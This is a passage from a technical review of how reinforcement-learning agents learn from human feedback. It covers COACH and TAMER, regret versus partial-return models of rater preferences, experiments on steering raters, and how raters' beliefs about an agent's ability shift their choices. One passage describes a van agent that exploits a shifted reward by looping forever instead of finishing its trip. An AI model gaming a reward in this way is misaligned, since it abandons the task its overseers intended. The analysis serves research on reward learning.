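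### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers who give this kind of feedback. It works in four steps:

1. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent chooses an action using those probabilities.
2. The trainer watches and gives a number, f, which can be positive, negative or zero.
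3. The algorithm calculates how to change the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make the chosen action more likely.
4. It changes the parameters in that direction if f is positive and in the opposite direction if f is negative. A larger f produces a larger change, and zero produces none.

In symbols, the change in the parameters θ is

Δθ = α × f × ∇_θ log π(s, a)

where α sets the size of the steps and the last term is the direction found in step 3. Standard "actor-critic" algorithms have the same structure, but a second piece of software, the critic, estimates whether each action went better or worse than expected. In COACH, the human trainer takes the critic's place.

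In the example with three actions, praise for the middling action makes a poor learner choose it more often. As the learner improves, the trainer's feedback on that action falls to zero and then becomes negative, which pushes the learner towards the best action. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals advantage on average, this process leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A real trainer can't see how likely the learner is to choose each action and has to estimate this by watching it, so the guarantee depends on how good those estimates are.

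The researchers also tested COACH on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, but people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so the algorithm applied feedback to the action from six steps earlier. The algorithm also kept a fading record of recent actions, which let one reward strengthen a whole sequence. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each.

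### Why TAMER can unlearn good behaviour

TAMER, an older method by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the feedback for each action in each situation and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this a policy-independent model, because it assumes that feedback depends only on how good an action is, not on the agent's current policy.

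This causes trouble when a trainer gives less praise for something the agent has already learned. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 10 for staying still and 5 for moving forward, so the agent stays still. The trainer approves but now gives only 1, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still. If that prediction falls below 5, the agent moves forward, even though the trainer has just praised it for staying still.

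MacGlashan and colleagues produced this result on the TurtleBot. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever a ball was in view, and to move forward if only a cylinder was in view. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

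TAMER learned three of the five robot behaviours but failed to learn the two that the trainer taught by combining simpler parts. The comparison favoured COACH, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit.

The researchers also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid with computer-generated feedback. When the feedback equalled advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs failed to improve in 100 attempts at the task. When the feedback instead rewarded correct actions by a fixed standard, both did well and TAMER was slightly better. However, the simulation used a simplified TAMER that, according to its published formula, added up feedback instead of predicting it. Weak praise therefore could not have lowered a score as it did on the robot, so the runs that failed must have done so for some other reason.

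### Later work on COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to deep neural networks. The original version used image features that the researchers designed by hand. The new one learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. This shows the algorithm can work in a richer setting, but the paper's account of how people give feedback comes from the earlier research.

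Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH algorithm can settle on a poor policy when trainers reward the immediate result of each action, or give 1 for the action they wanted and 0 for anything else. This is because COACH does not account for how much less a later reward is worth. It should still work when trainers give feedback equal to advantage. In one of their examples, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. If a reward one step later is worth less than 60% of an immediate one, the agent should go right, but COACH would still favour going left.

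Shah and colleagues proposed a modified version, E-COACH, and proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. They wanted an algorithm that would work without knowing in advance which kind a trainer would give. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) suggests instead inferring the trainer's approach from the feedback and adapting to it. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, TAMER again had difficulty with feedback based on advantage, though they say its behaviour in this case is not fully understood.

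The same concern could apply to reward models, since Arumugam and colleagues describe the preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues as inspired by TAMER. Paired comparisons give some protection, because a rater's strictness cancels out when it applies equally to both outputs.

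## Delivery routes with different starting points: judging the result or the decision

When people compare two clips of an agent at work, they may judge what the agent achieved in each clip, or how well it acted given where it started. These can lead to different choices if the agent started in a worse position in one clip. Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people judge what the agent achieved. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula that assumes people judge the agent's decisions, and tests it against the usual one on people's choices between routes for a delivery van. The new formula fitted the choices better, but people seem to have given only about half as much credit for a bad starting position as it predicts.

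### Partial return and regret

Partial return is the sum of the rewards that an agent collects during a clip. Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, assumed that raters compare partial returns, which take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

The alternative is regret, which measures how far an agent fell short of the best it could have done from its starting point. If every move has a predictable result, then

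regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V(start) is the highest total reward that the agent could still collect from its starting position, and V(end) is the highest total it could still collect from the position where the clip stops. An agent that makes only the best moves has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it. Raters who judge by regret tend to choose the clip with less of it:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

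Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step it takes, and the trip ends when it reaches the goal. V is then the negative of the number of steps left. On route A, the van starts 10 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps closer. On route B, it starts 4 steps from the goal, moves 1 step farther away, and then returns to its starting point.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | −10 | −4 |
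| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V(end) | −8 | −4 |
| Partial return + V(end) | −10 | −6 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

Each van lost 2 points, so partial return predicts a tie. Regret predicts that raters will choose A 88% of the time, because A's van made no mistakes while B's wasted two steps.

Knox and colleagues also considered a formula that adds V(end) to the partial return but leaves out V(start), since they thought people might well ignore where a route began. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a related formula in 2024. It predicts that raters will choose B about 98% of the time, because B's van is closer to the goal when the clip stops. The regret formula is the only one that allows for the hard start.

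### Good decisions with bad results

When luck affects the outcome, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of a single move more generally:

regret of a move = V(s) − Q(s, a)

V and Q are the expected totals from the advantage formula, but calculated for the best possible policy instead of the learner's usual one. Both average over the possible outcomes, so a move's regret does not depend on how the move turned out.

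In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice and has zero regret even when the agent loses. A rater who judges by partial return would rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. If the prize falls to 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe, but the rater's ranking stays the same. If she always follows this ranking, nobody can work out from her choices whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the gamble in the first case, win or lose, and the safe option in the second.

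Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to identify the best policies, whereas unlimited comparisons based on partial return sometimes are not. They also simulated 100 random delivery grids, using each formula to train a van on choices generated by that same formula. With 10 choices, the van performed near-optimally in 66 grids when trained with regret and in 52 when trained with partial return. With 3,000 choices, it did so in 96 and 91 grids.

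These results are a reason to want raters to judge by regret, but finding out whether they do requires data on real choices.

### What people chose

Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the rules of a delivery game scored in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares also had a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants drove a van on practice maps and then on the 10 × 10 map used in the study. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long. They could choose one route, call the two the same or say they couldn't tell.

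The researchers kept only participants who seemed to understand the game. Of the 143 people, they removed 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a route that hit a sheep over one that did not, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The results therefore describe the third of participants who understood the task best, after more training than many raters receive.

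The researchers then measured how well each formula predicted the choices, using the same kind of loss that developers use to fit reward models, where lower is better. For each formula, they adjusted the scale of the rewards on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. A formula that gave a probability of about 57% to every choice the raters made would have a loss of 0.57, and one that gave 54% would have a loss of 0.62. Neither formula predicts individual choices well, but regret improves on guessing by about 60% more than partial return does.

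A second test used pairs of routes with the same difference in partial return, $1 in one set and $2 in the other. Within each set, participants still tended to choose the route that had improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards collected along the way.

The correlation is weaker evidence that participants allowed for a hard start. The test combines the start and end values, because the improvement in a van's position is V(end) − V(start). Participants who looked only at where each van finished could have produced the same correlation.

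### How much credit for a hard start?

Knox and colleagues came closer to an answer by fitting a formula that gives each of the three quantities its own weight. The table compares the fitted weights with those that the other formulas assume, all rescaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

| Formula | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial return plus end value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
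| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to participants' choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

A weight of −1 on V(start) would mean that participants allowed fully for the starting position, and a weight of 0 would mean that they didn't allow for it at all. Their choices imply about half the full allowance. The admissions staff in Swift and colleagues' experiment also made close to half the full allowance for strict grading, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. The fitted formula had a loss of 0.55, slightly better than regret.

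Half an allowance for the starting point is not enough to put route A ahead of route B. Before rescaling, the fitted weights were −0.18 for the start, 0.34 and 0.32, which predict that raters would choose A 45% of the time. With no allowance (a first weight of zero), this falls to 22%. With a full allowance (weights of −0.34, 0.34 and 0.34), it rises to 66%. That is below the 88% in the earlier example because real participants were less consistent than assumed in that example.

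Participants seem to have paid less attention to the van's starting position than to its final one, or to have thought the start deserved less credit. They may have struggled to tell how good a starting position was, because the researchers designed the map so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to find. However, the final position should have been about as hard to judge, and participants gave it nearly its full weight.

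The weights are averages over all 50 people, so half could have made a full allowance while the other half made none. Knox and colleagues also give no margin of error for the weights. A van's position usually changes little in three moves, so the effects of the start and the end are hard to separate.

The researchers also used the participants' choices to train vans. Both partial return and regret led to near-optimal driving with the full set of choices, but regret did so more often with small subsets. Regret also matched or beat the formula without V(start) and the fitted formula at every dataset size. However, the fitted formula had predicted the choices best, so a formula's success in training does not reliably show how people judge.

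### Do raters know the best route?

To judge by regret, a rater needs some idea of the best an agent could have done. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic for raters with little expertise. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object to the formula mainly because raters may not know the best policy, particularly in complicated environments, and so can't estimate how far an agent fell short of it.

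In the alternative model, raters add up the rewards in a clip and then estimate how well the agent would do if it carried on with its current policy. The formula has no term for the starting position. Raters need to understand only the behaviour they are shown, and they can get some sense of it by watching.

This objection is reasonable, but it is not evidence about how people judge, because Assmus and colleagues tested their training algorithm on simulated robots and a language model, with software supplying all the preferences. In the van study, regret predicted participants' choices better than partial return did, even though participants would often have had trouble finding the best route. They may have needed only a rough sense of whether the van was heading the right way, which is much easier to get from a small map than from, say, a legal argument.

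The objection also suggests another reason someone might choose route A. A rater who sees B's van move back and return may expect it to keep doing this and never arrive, while A's van looks as though it will drive straight to the goal. She would then choose A because of what she expects to happen next, without giving it any credit for starting farther away. Such expectations could explain some of the apparent allowance in the van study, since Knox and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought the vans would do after the clips ended. The next section covers experiments on what raters believe an agent can do.

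### Changing how people judge

Developers could also try to get raters to judge in the way that their formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- **Displayed information.** Participants saw a number next to each route, either its partial return or its regret. The researchers did not tell them to use it.
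- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing routes by it and received feedback.
- **Wording.** The researchers changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgments by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

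Each experiment had a control group that received no such help. The researchers then checked whether the intended formula predicted choices better for the people they had tried to influence than for the control group.

| Method | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed information | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
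| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Wording | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

In the different game, participants guided a spaceship to Earth. Those trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained to use partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them out. Regret training also had less room to change people's judgments, because the control group already followed regret more closely than the partial-return group followed partial return.

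A further wording experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad result. Asking about decision-making did not significantly shift judgements towards regret, but asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did (p < 0.05). The researchers had written that question to encourage a different way of judging that gives credit for lucky outcomes. Developers evidently can't assume that raters will interpret a question as intended.

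These experiments provide little evidence about whether people allow for a hard start. In the training and wording experiments, both routes in a pair began on the same square, so V(start) cancelled out, just as an equal allowance for two answers does. Participants who moved towards regret were giving more weight to where each van ended up. Only the experiment with displayed information compared routes with different starts, and participants there could just choose the route with the smaller number. Researchers also can't display regret unless they know the true rewards, which they don't when they are using people's choices to learn them.

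The smaller experiments have other weaknesses. Ten people supplied all 500 choices in each training group, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual people could have had a large effect. In the first training experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may no longer have been comparable, even though the researchers had assigned people at random.

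### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret and developers assume partial return, the resulting scores will not mean what the developers think. Measured against the best possible policy, a move's advantage is its regret with the sign reversed. We can therefore write the regret formula as

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(total advantage of A − total advantage of B)

This has the same form as the partial return formula, with advantages in place of rewards. A developer who fits the partial return formula to choices based on regret will therefore learn advantages and mistake them for rewards. Knox and several of the same researchers examined this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) and argued that it need not do much harm if developers avoid one problem.

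In the example with routes A and B, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage of a step towards the goal is 0. The advantage of a step away is −2, because the van loses one point for that step and another for the step back. If a developer trains a van with these advantages as rewards, it will still learn to drive straight to the goal, since the direct route totals 0 and any detour totals less. It may learn faster, because each wrong turn brings an immediate penalty.

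The problem arises because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. If all the routes are the same length, scores of 2 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away fit people's choices just as well as 0 and −2. But a van trained on the higher scores earns 2 points every time it steps away from the goal and back, so it can collect points forever by never arriving.

Knox and colleagues had this kind of problem with their human data. They measured driving on a scale where 0 is as good as random moves and 1 is the best possible. When they left out comparisons that included a route ending early, fitting the partial return formula produced a van that scored −12.7, while the regret formula scored 0.999 on the same data. Including those comparisons solved the problem, because the researchers fixed the reward after the end of a trip at zero, which gave the other scores a reference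 point. Another solution is to have the van always take the move with the highest advantage, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change which move that is.

Even when the van learns to drive well, readers can go wrong by treating the scores as a measure of results. Route A has a total advantage of 0 and route B has −2, which correctly reflects the better decisions made by A's van. But B's van finishes 4 steps from its goal and A's finishes 8 steps away, so a customer waiting for a parcel would prefer B's result.

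For language models, regret and partial return often predict the same choice. If an answer completes the task, no reward remains to be earned, so V(end) is zero. If both models also had the same question and tools, V(start) is equal too, and the two formulas agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standard way of training language models can follow from either formula. They consider the regret version more natural because the other requires the somewhat arbitrary assumption that only the immediate reward for an answer matters. The regret version uses the advantage, which already includes later effects, such as how the answer affects the rest of a conversation.

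The formulas give different results when one model had a search engine and the other did not. In the Clifton Suspension Bridge example, suppose the full date was the best answer the first model could give with web search, and the year alone was the best the second could give from memory. Both answers then have zero regret. Raters who judged by regret would choose each half the time, while those who judged by partial return would usually choose the full date. The van study doesn't show which way raters would judge. Its participants could see where each van started and had driven the same roads themselves, but few raters have tried to answer questions using only a language model's memory.

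## Self-driving car videos: how beliefs about the agent's ability change preferences

Raters' beliefs about an agent's ability seem to affect which of its actions they prefer. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed people a simulated car driving well or badly, then asked them to choose between faster and more cautious driving. People who had watched the bad driving leaned more towards caution. The difference was small, and the researchers measured it only in answers that people were extremely confident about.

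### The cliff road

Dandekar and colleagues start with an imaginary car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or by a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that drives imperfectly might go over the edge, either while trying to copy a clip of that road or farther along it. A rater who prefers the cliff road because she assumes perfect driving may therefore train the car to attempt something it can't do.

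The regret formula makes the same assumption. Dandekar and colleagues replace its best possible policy with π_belief, the policy that the rater imagines the agent will follow after training. Her capability belief is the value she puts on each action if the agent then behaves as she imagines. Leaving out discounting, the new formula is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α × (believed advantage of A − believed advantage of B))

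The believed advantage of a clip is the total advantage of its moves under π_belief. The number α measures how consistently the rater follows her own judgment. Dandekar and colleagues mention that a rater may have in mind the agent's current behaviour, similar agents she has seen before, or the best she thinks such an agent could ever do, but they did not test which of these people use.

Suppose the car loses 1 point for each minute of driving and 100 for going over the cliff. Two clips start at the same junction and each last five minutes. One stops on the cliff road, 5 minutes from the destination, and the other stops on the inland road, 15 minutes away. If every move has a predictable result, the believed advantages in a clip add up to its partial return plus V(end) minus V(start), as they do for regret, but V is now the total that the rater expects the imagined driver to earn from that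 point on. V(start) is the same for both clips, so it cancels when they are compared.

| | Cliff road | Inland road |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −5 | −5 |
| V(end) for a perfect driver | −5 | −15 |
| Partial return + V(end) | −10 | −20 |
| V(end) for a driver with a 20% chance of falling | −24 | −15 |
| Partial return + V(end) | −29 | −20 |

The −24 is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−100), ignoring the minutes driven before a fall. A rater who imagines a perfect driver prefers the cliff road. The two roads have equal expected scores when the chance of a fall is about one in ten, so a rater who expects a fall one time in five prefers the inland road.

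This formula leaves out one of the two dangers in the example, that the car might fall while copying the clip. If both clips continued to the destination, V(end) would be zero for each, and the totals would be −10 and −20 whatever the rater thought of the driver. The formula therefore predicts that she would favour the cliff road, because her beliefs affect only what happens after a clip ends. A real rater might still worry about a fall. Developers could include this danger by asking raters about single moves, because everything after the first move would then depend on the imagined driver.

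### Choices after watching a good or bad driver

Dandekar and colleagues used a driving simulator and randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third group saw no video. The two video groups also wrote about which skills the car should learn to drive better.

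Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. Both clips in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car got farther by driving in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake. In one pair, for example, the car stayed behind a slow vehicle in one clip and overtook it in the other. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, to get them to think about how a learning agent would behave and not just about the clips.

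Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers then removed eight of these at random to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's extremely confident answers into a single score and compared the groups using rank-based tests.

The groups differed significantly in the overall test (p = 0.033). In pairwise tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, people who had watched the unsafe video favoured cautious driving more than those who had watched the safe one (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video (p = 0.229 for the unsafe video and 0.847 for the safe one), so we can't tell from this experiment whether bad driving made people more cautious, good driving made them bolder, or both.

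The researchers call the difference between the video groups small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the unsafe video would have the more cautious score about 66% of the time, counting each tie as half.

The p-values are slightly inconsistent. With an overall p-value of 0.033, the corrected pairwise p-value can't be lower than about 0.027, so the 0.015 probably comes from slightly different data. That value would fit the 146 people who remained before the random removals. The difference is probably significant in both sets of data, but the evidence is a little weaker than a p-value of 0.015 would indicate.

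### Who and what the analysis left out

The attention checks removed 113 people, or 44% of the sample. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and to running a red light, and say they were extremely confident in both choices. These checks are reasonable, but they favour people who readily use the ends of a scale. The videos could also have affected who passed, since someone who has just watched several crashes may react differently to another. Similar numbers passed in each group (46 in the safe group and 50 in each of the others), which is some evidence against this if the groups started out about the same size.

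Keeping only extremely confident answers is harder to defend. Dandekar and colleagues explain that low confidence in online studies often means someone is rushing or not paying attention. But the videos may have changed people's confidence as well as their choices.

Suppose a participant would choose the cautious clip in eight pairs and the faster clip in seven, whichever video she had seen. If seeing the crashes leaves her extremely confident about all eight cautious choices but only two of the faster ones, the analysis will treat 80% of her choices as cautious instead of 53%. But her choices would be the same, and a standard reward model learns only from choices. The researchers call their analysis conservative because they used a strict correction for multiple tests, but that correction does not address this problem. Results for all the answers would help, but the paper doesn't give them.

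It is also unclear whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. To check, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how safe participants' comments implied the car was, and comments from the unsafe group got lower ratings. But someone who has just watched a car hit obstacles may only be describing the video when she writes that the car should learn to avoid them.

The unsafe video may instead have made people more worried about driving in general. More participants in the unsafe group than in any other said they would not ride in a self-driving car. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their interfaces to influence people's stated preferences without changing what they wanted, but a video of crashes could easily change both. Another group that watched a different car crash would have helped separate the two explanations.

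The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that seeing an agent's past behaviour can change raters' preferences, at least the confident ones. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about the agent's ability caused the change.

### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also define the belief that raters should ideally hold about an agent's ability. For a fixed set of comparisons, it is a belief that leads raters to give the answers that produce the best trained policy. If developers had unlimited, error-free comparisons and an agent that could learn any policy, raters should assume that the agent will behave perfectly. For a more limited agent, the researchers argue that raters should judge actions by the best policy the agent can achieve.

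They then prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the difference between the rater's value and the ideal value for one action in one situation. Let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Then

J(rater's belief) ≥ J(ideal belief) − δ / (1 − γ)

where J is the total discounted reward that we can expect from the trained policy. A wrong value matters only if it makes a worse action look better than the best one. The agent then loses at most δ each time it takes that action. Even if it does so at every step, the losses add up to no more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ / (1 − γ). If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, for example, the loss can't exceed 20.

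If the rater is wrong about several actions, the largest δ sets the limit. A tighter limit also accounts for how often the agent reaches each situation. In the same example, if the situation makes up 5% of the agent's discounted time, the limit falls from 20 to 1.

The theorem assumes that raters compare single moves and never choose at random, that the agent stores a separate choice for every situation, and that training satisfies every preference. Another version allows for random errors, but its limit is more complicated. None of the versions covers neural networks, where a change in one situation can alter behaviour in others. The proof also assumes that the ideal belief gives the true values of actions under the best trained policy, which the definition does not require.

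The researchers used a simulation to test whether correcting raters' beliefs improves an agent, which the limit on losses does not show. The agent moved on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The researchers limited its ability by making some of its moves random. At a noise level of 0.3, for example, it moved at random 30% of the time. Simulated raters assumed a noise level, rightly or wrongly, and compared routes using the belief-based formula. The table shows the average return after training, where higher is better.

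| Noise assumed by raters | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. When raters assumed too little noise for the noisiest agents, the agents learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell. But at an actual noise level of 0.1, assuming a perfect agent gave a much better result than the correct belief (3.11 against 1.47). At 0.3, the correct belief was only slightly better than assuming a perfect agent (−3.70 against −4.07), and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

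In every column, assuming noise of 0.1 gave worse results than assuming no noise, even for the agents with noise of 0.3 and 0.5, where 0.1 was closer to the truth. Preferences based on that assumption were apparently poor training data for all of these agents. The result also raises a problem for Dandekar and colleagues' description of the ideal belief as an accurate one. By their definition, the accurate belief was not ideal for the agent with noise of 0.1, because a false belief produced a better policy.

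In this grid, underestimating a good agent lowered its return more than overestimating a bad one. Treating the perfect agent as the noisiest lowered its return by 4.45, while treating the noisiest agent as perfect lowered its return by 1.09. A developer who thought all four noise levels equally likely would do best on average by having raters assume the agent is perfect (−0.37, against −2.09 for the next best assumption). This could easily change in a setting where falls are much worse than detours, but developers can't assume that low expectations are the safe choice.

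### Should raters favour what a limited agent can do?

The case for doing so is strongest when the limits are permanent. If a car has an unusually wide turning circle, training can't make it turn more tightly, and praise for tight turns will only teach it to attempt turns it can't make.

Other limits are temporary. If developers reuse preferences collected for a weak agent to train a better driver, the new agent may learn to take the inland road because raters doubted the earlier one.

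Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest a way to separate what raters want from what they expect to happen. They assume raters judge a clip by its partial return plus V(end), where V is the rater's own estimate of future rewards and may be wrong. They then learn the reward function and V separately.

In their example, a robot has to reach some treasure quickly. A rater wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the left side of the map, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a move to the left. An agent that knows the real map and interprets her choice using the regret formula will wrongly conclude that she values the left side for its own sake. With two functions, V captures her false belief, and the agent can still learn that she only wants the treasure.

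On the cliff road, V would likewise include a rater's doubts about what the car would do after the clip, and a better driver could use the rewards to plan its own route. The method is appealing because nobody has to correct the rater's beliefs. But V(end) doesn't include any fear that the car would fall while copying the clip, so that fear could still distort the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on simulated choices, and real raters may not judge clips the way it assumes.

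Developers can also account for an agent's limits after collecting the ratings. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They trained models on half of the preference data, measured how well the models predicted the preferences in the other half, and classed the comparisons predicted worst as difficult.

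Leaving out the most difficult comparisons improved the final models. Across three model sizes, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult comparisons can exceed a model's capacity.

This supports matching the training data to the learner, but it could hold even if raters don't favour easier answers. Some of the difficult comparisons may also be mislabelled. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the preferences in the most difficult 40%, which did not help. However, reversing all of those preferences would help only if most of them were wrong.

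### Telling raters about an agent's limits, or showing them

Dandekar and colleagues recommend two ways to make raters' beliefs more accurate. Developers could tell raters about an agent's known limits, such as gaps in its training data or a wide turning circle. They could also collect preferences in rounds, train the agent after each round, and show raters its latest behaviour before they choose again. The researchers acknowledge that the first method depends on whether raters can understand technical information. The second is easier for raters, and developers need only run the current policy to produce the examples.

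However, in the theory, the relevant beliefs are about the agent *after* training, but the examples show how it behaves now. Raters who see the agent drive poorly in an early round may train it to avoid anything difficult. If it then never drives near a cliff, later videos will not show whether it has become good enough to do so.

Raters may also draw the wrong conclusions from genuine examples. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people judge a language model's chances on one question after seeing it answer another. It describes a case in which one model is better than another on every question but makes more mistakes in use, because people misjudge where it will succeed and give it the wrong questions. A few examples could mislead raters in the same way, particularly with a general-purpose model that is good at some tasks and bad at others.

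A developer could also choose examples to get the ratings it wants. If one video can change people's preferences, a company that shows only its car's best drives might persuade raters to favour bolder driving. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour. Their experiment did not test the effect of such a sample. The two groups watched very different driving and then judged clips from the same collection, so at least one of the videos must have given a false impression of the car.

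### Credit for working under a handicap

The car study does not test whether raters give an agent extra credit for working under a handicap. Both clips in a pair showed the same car, so any general credit for its limited ability would apply equally to both. Participants who had seen the car that drove poorly tended to prefer the clips in which it took fewer risks, although a rater who rewards success at difficult tasks might be especially impressed when it managed to overtake. Because participants were helping to train the car, preferring caution makes sense even if they admired the overtaking.

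Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something closer to leniency towards a weak agent in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each participant watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The researchers programmed the robot to succeed without help in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the rest. Participants thought the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.

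People supervising the weak robot did not correct 11.3% of the attempts that were going to fail, compared with 2.8% for the strong robot. People supervising the strong robot also interfered more often when it was going to succeed (9.8% against 2.0%). Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite of both results because they expected people to trust the strong robot. They suggest that people held the strong robot to a higher standard and gave the weak one the "benefit of the doubt". Participants in the virtual-dog experiment were similarly more lenient with a badly trained dog.

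Supervising the weak robot was also more work, since 48 of its 64 attempts needed correcting, compared with 16 for the strong robot. But tiredness probably doesn't explain the missed corrections, because participants missed more of them in the first half of the session than in the second. Some participants may have waited to see where the arm was going and reacted too late, so a missed correction doesn't show that they approved of what the robot did. The researchers also came up with their explanation only after their predictions had failed, so it needs a separate test.

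None of these experiments on beliefs had participants rate language models, and Dandekar and colleagues did not train a car on their participants' choices. Still, the cliff road case is much like the Clifton Suspension Bridge example. Suppose a model without a search engine writes two correct replies, one giving the full date and the other only the year. A rater who thinks the model remembers exact dates has reason to choose the full date. If she thinks it usually guesses the day, she has reason to choose the year, because rewarding the full date could teach the model to keep guessing.

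## What annotators of language models are shown and told

Judging by their published instructions, developers tell annotators almost nothing about the conditions under which a model produced an answer. Some ask annotators to excuse an answer for being out of date or for not doing something impossible, but they seldom explain what a particular model could or couldn't do.

Few developers publish the instructions they give annotators. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The instructions below come from OpenAI, Stanford University and NVIDIA, and the newest are from 2025. The companies behind today's leading models may instruct their annotators differently.

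### Five sets of instructions

OpenAI hired contractors to judge outputs for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors read a user's request, scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs for that request, usually four to nine. The published excerpts from their instructions include nothing about the models' size, training or tools. In borderline cases, contractors had to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant, and a customer has little reason to care how hard the assistant's job was.

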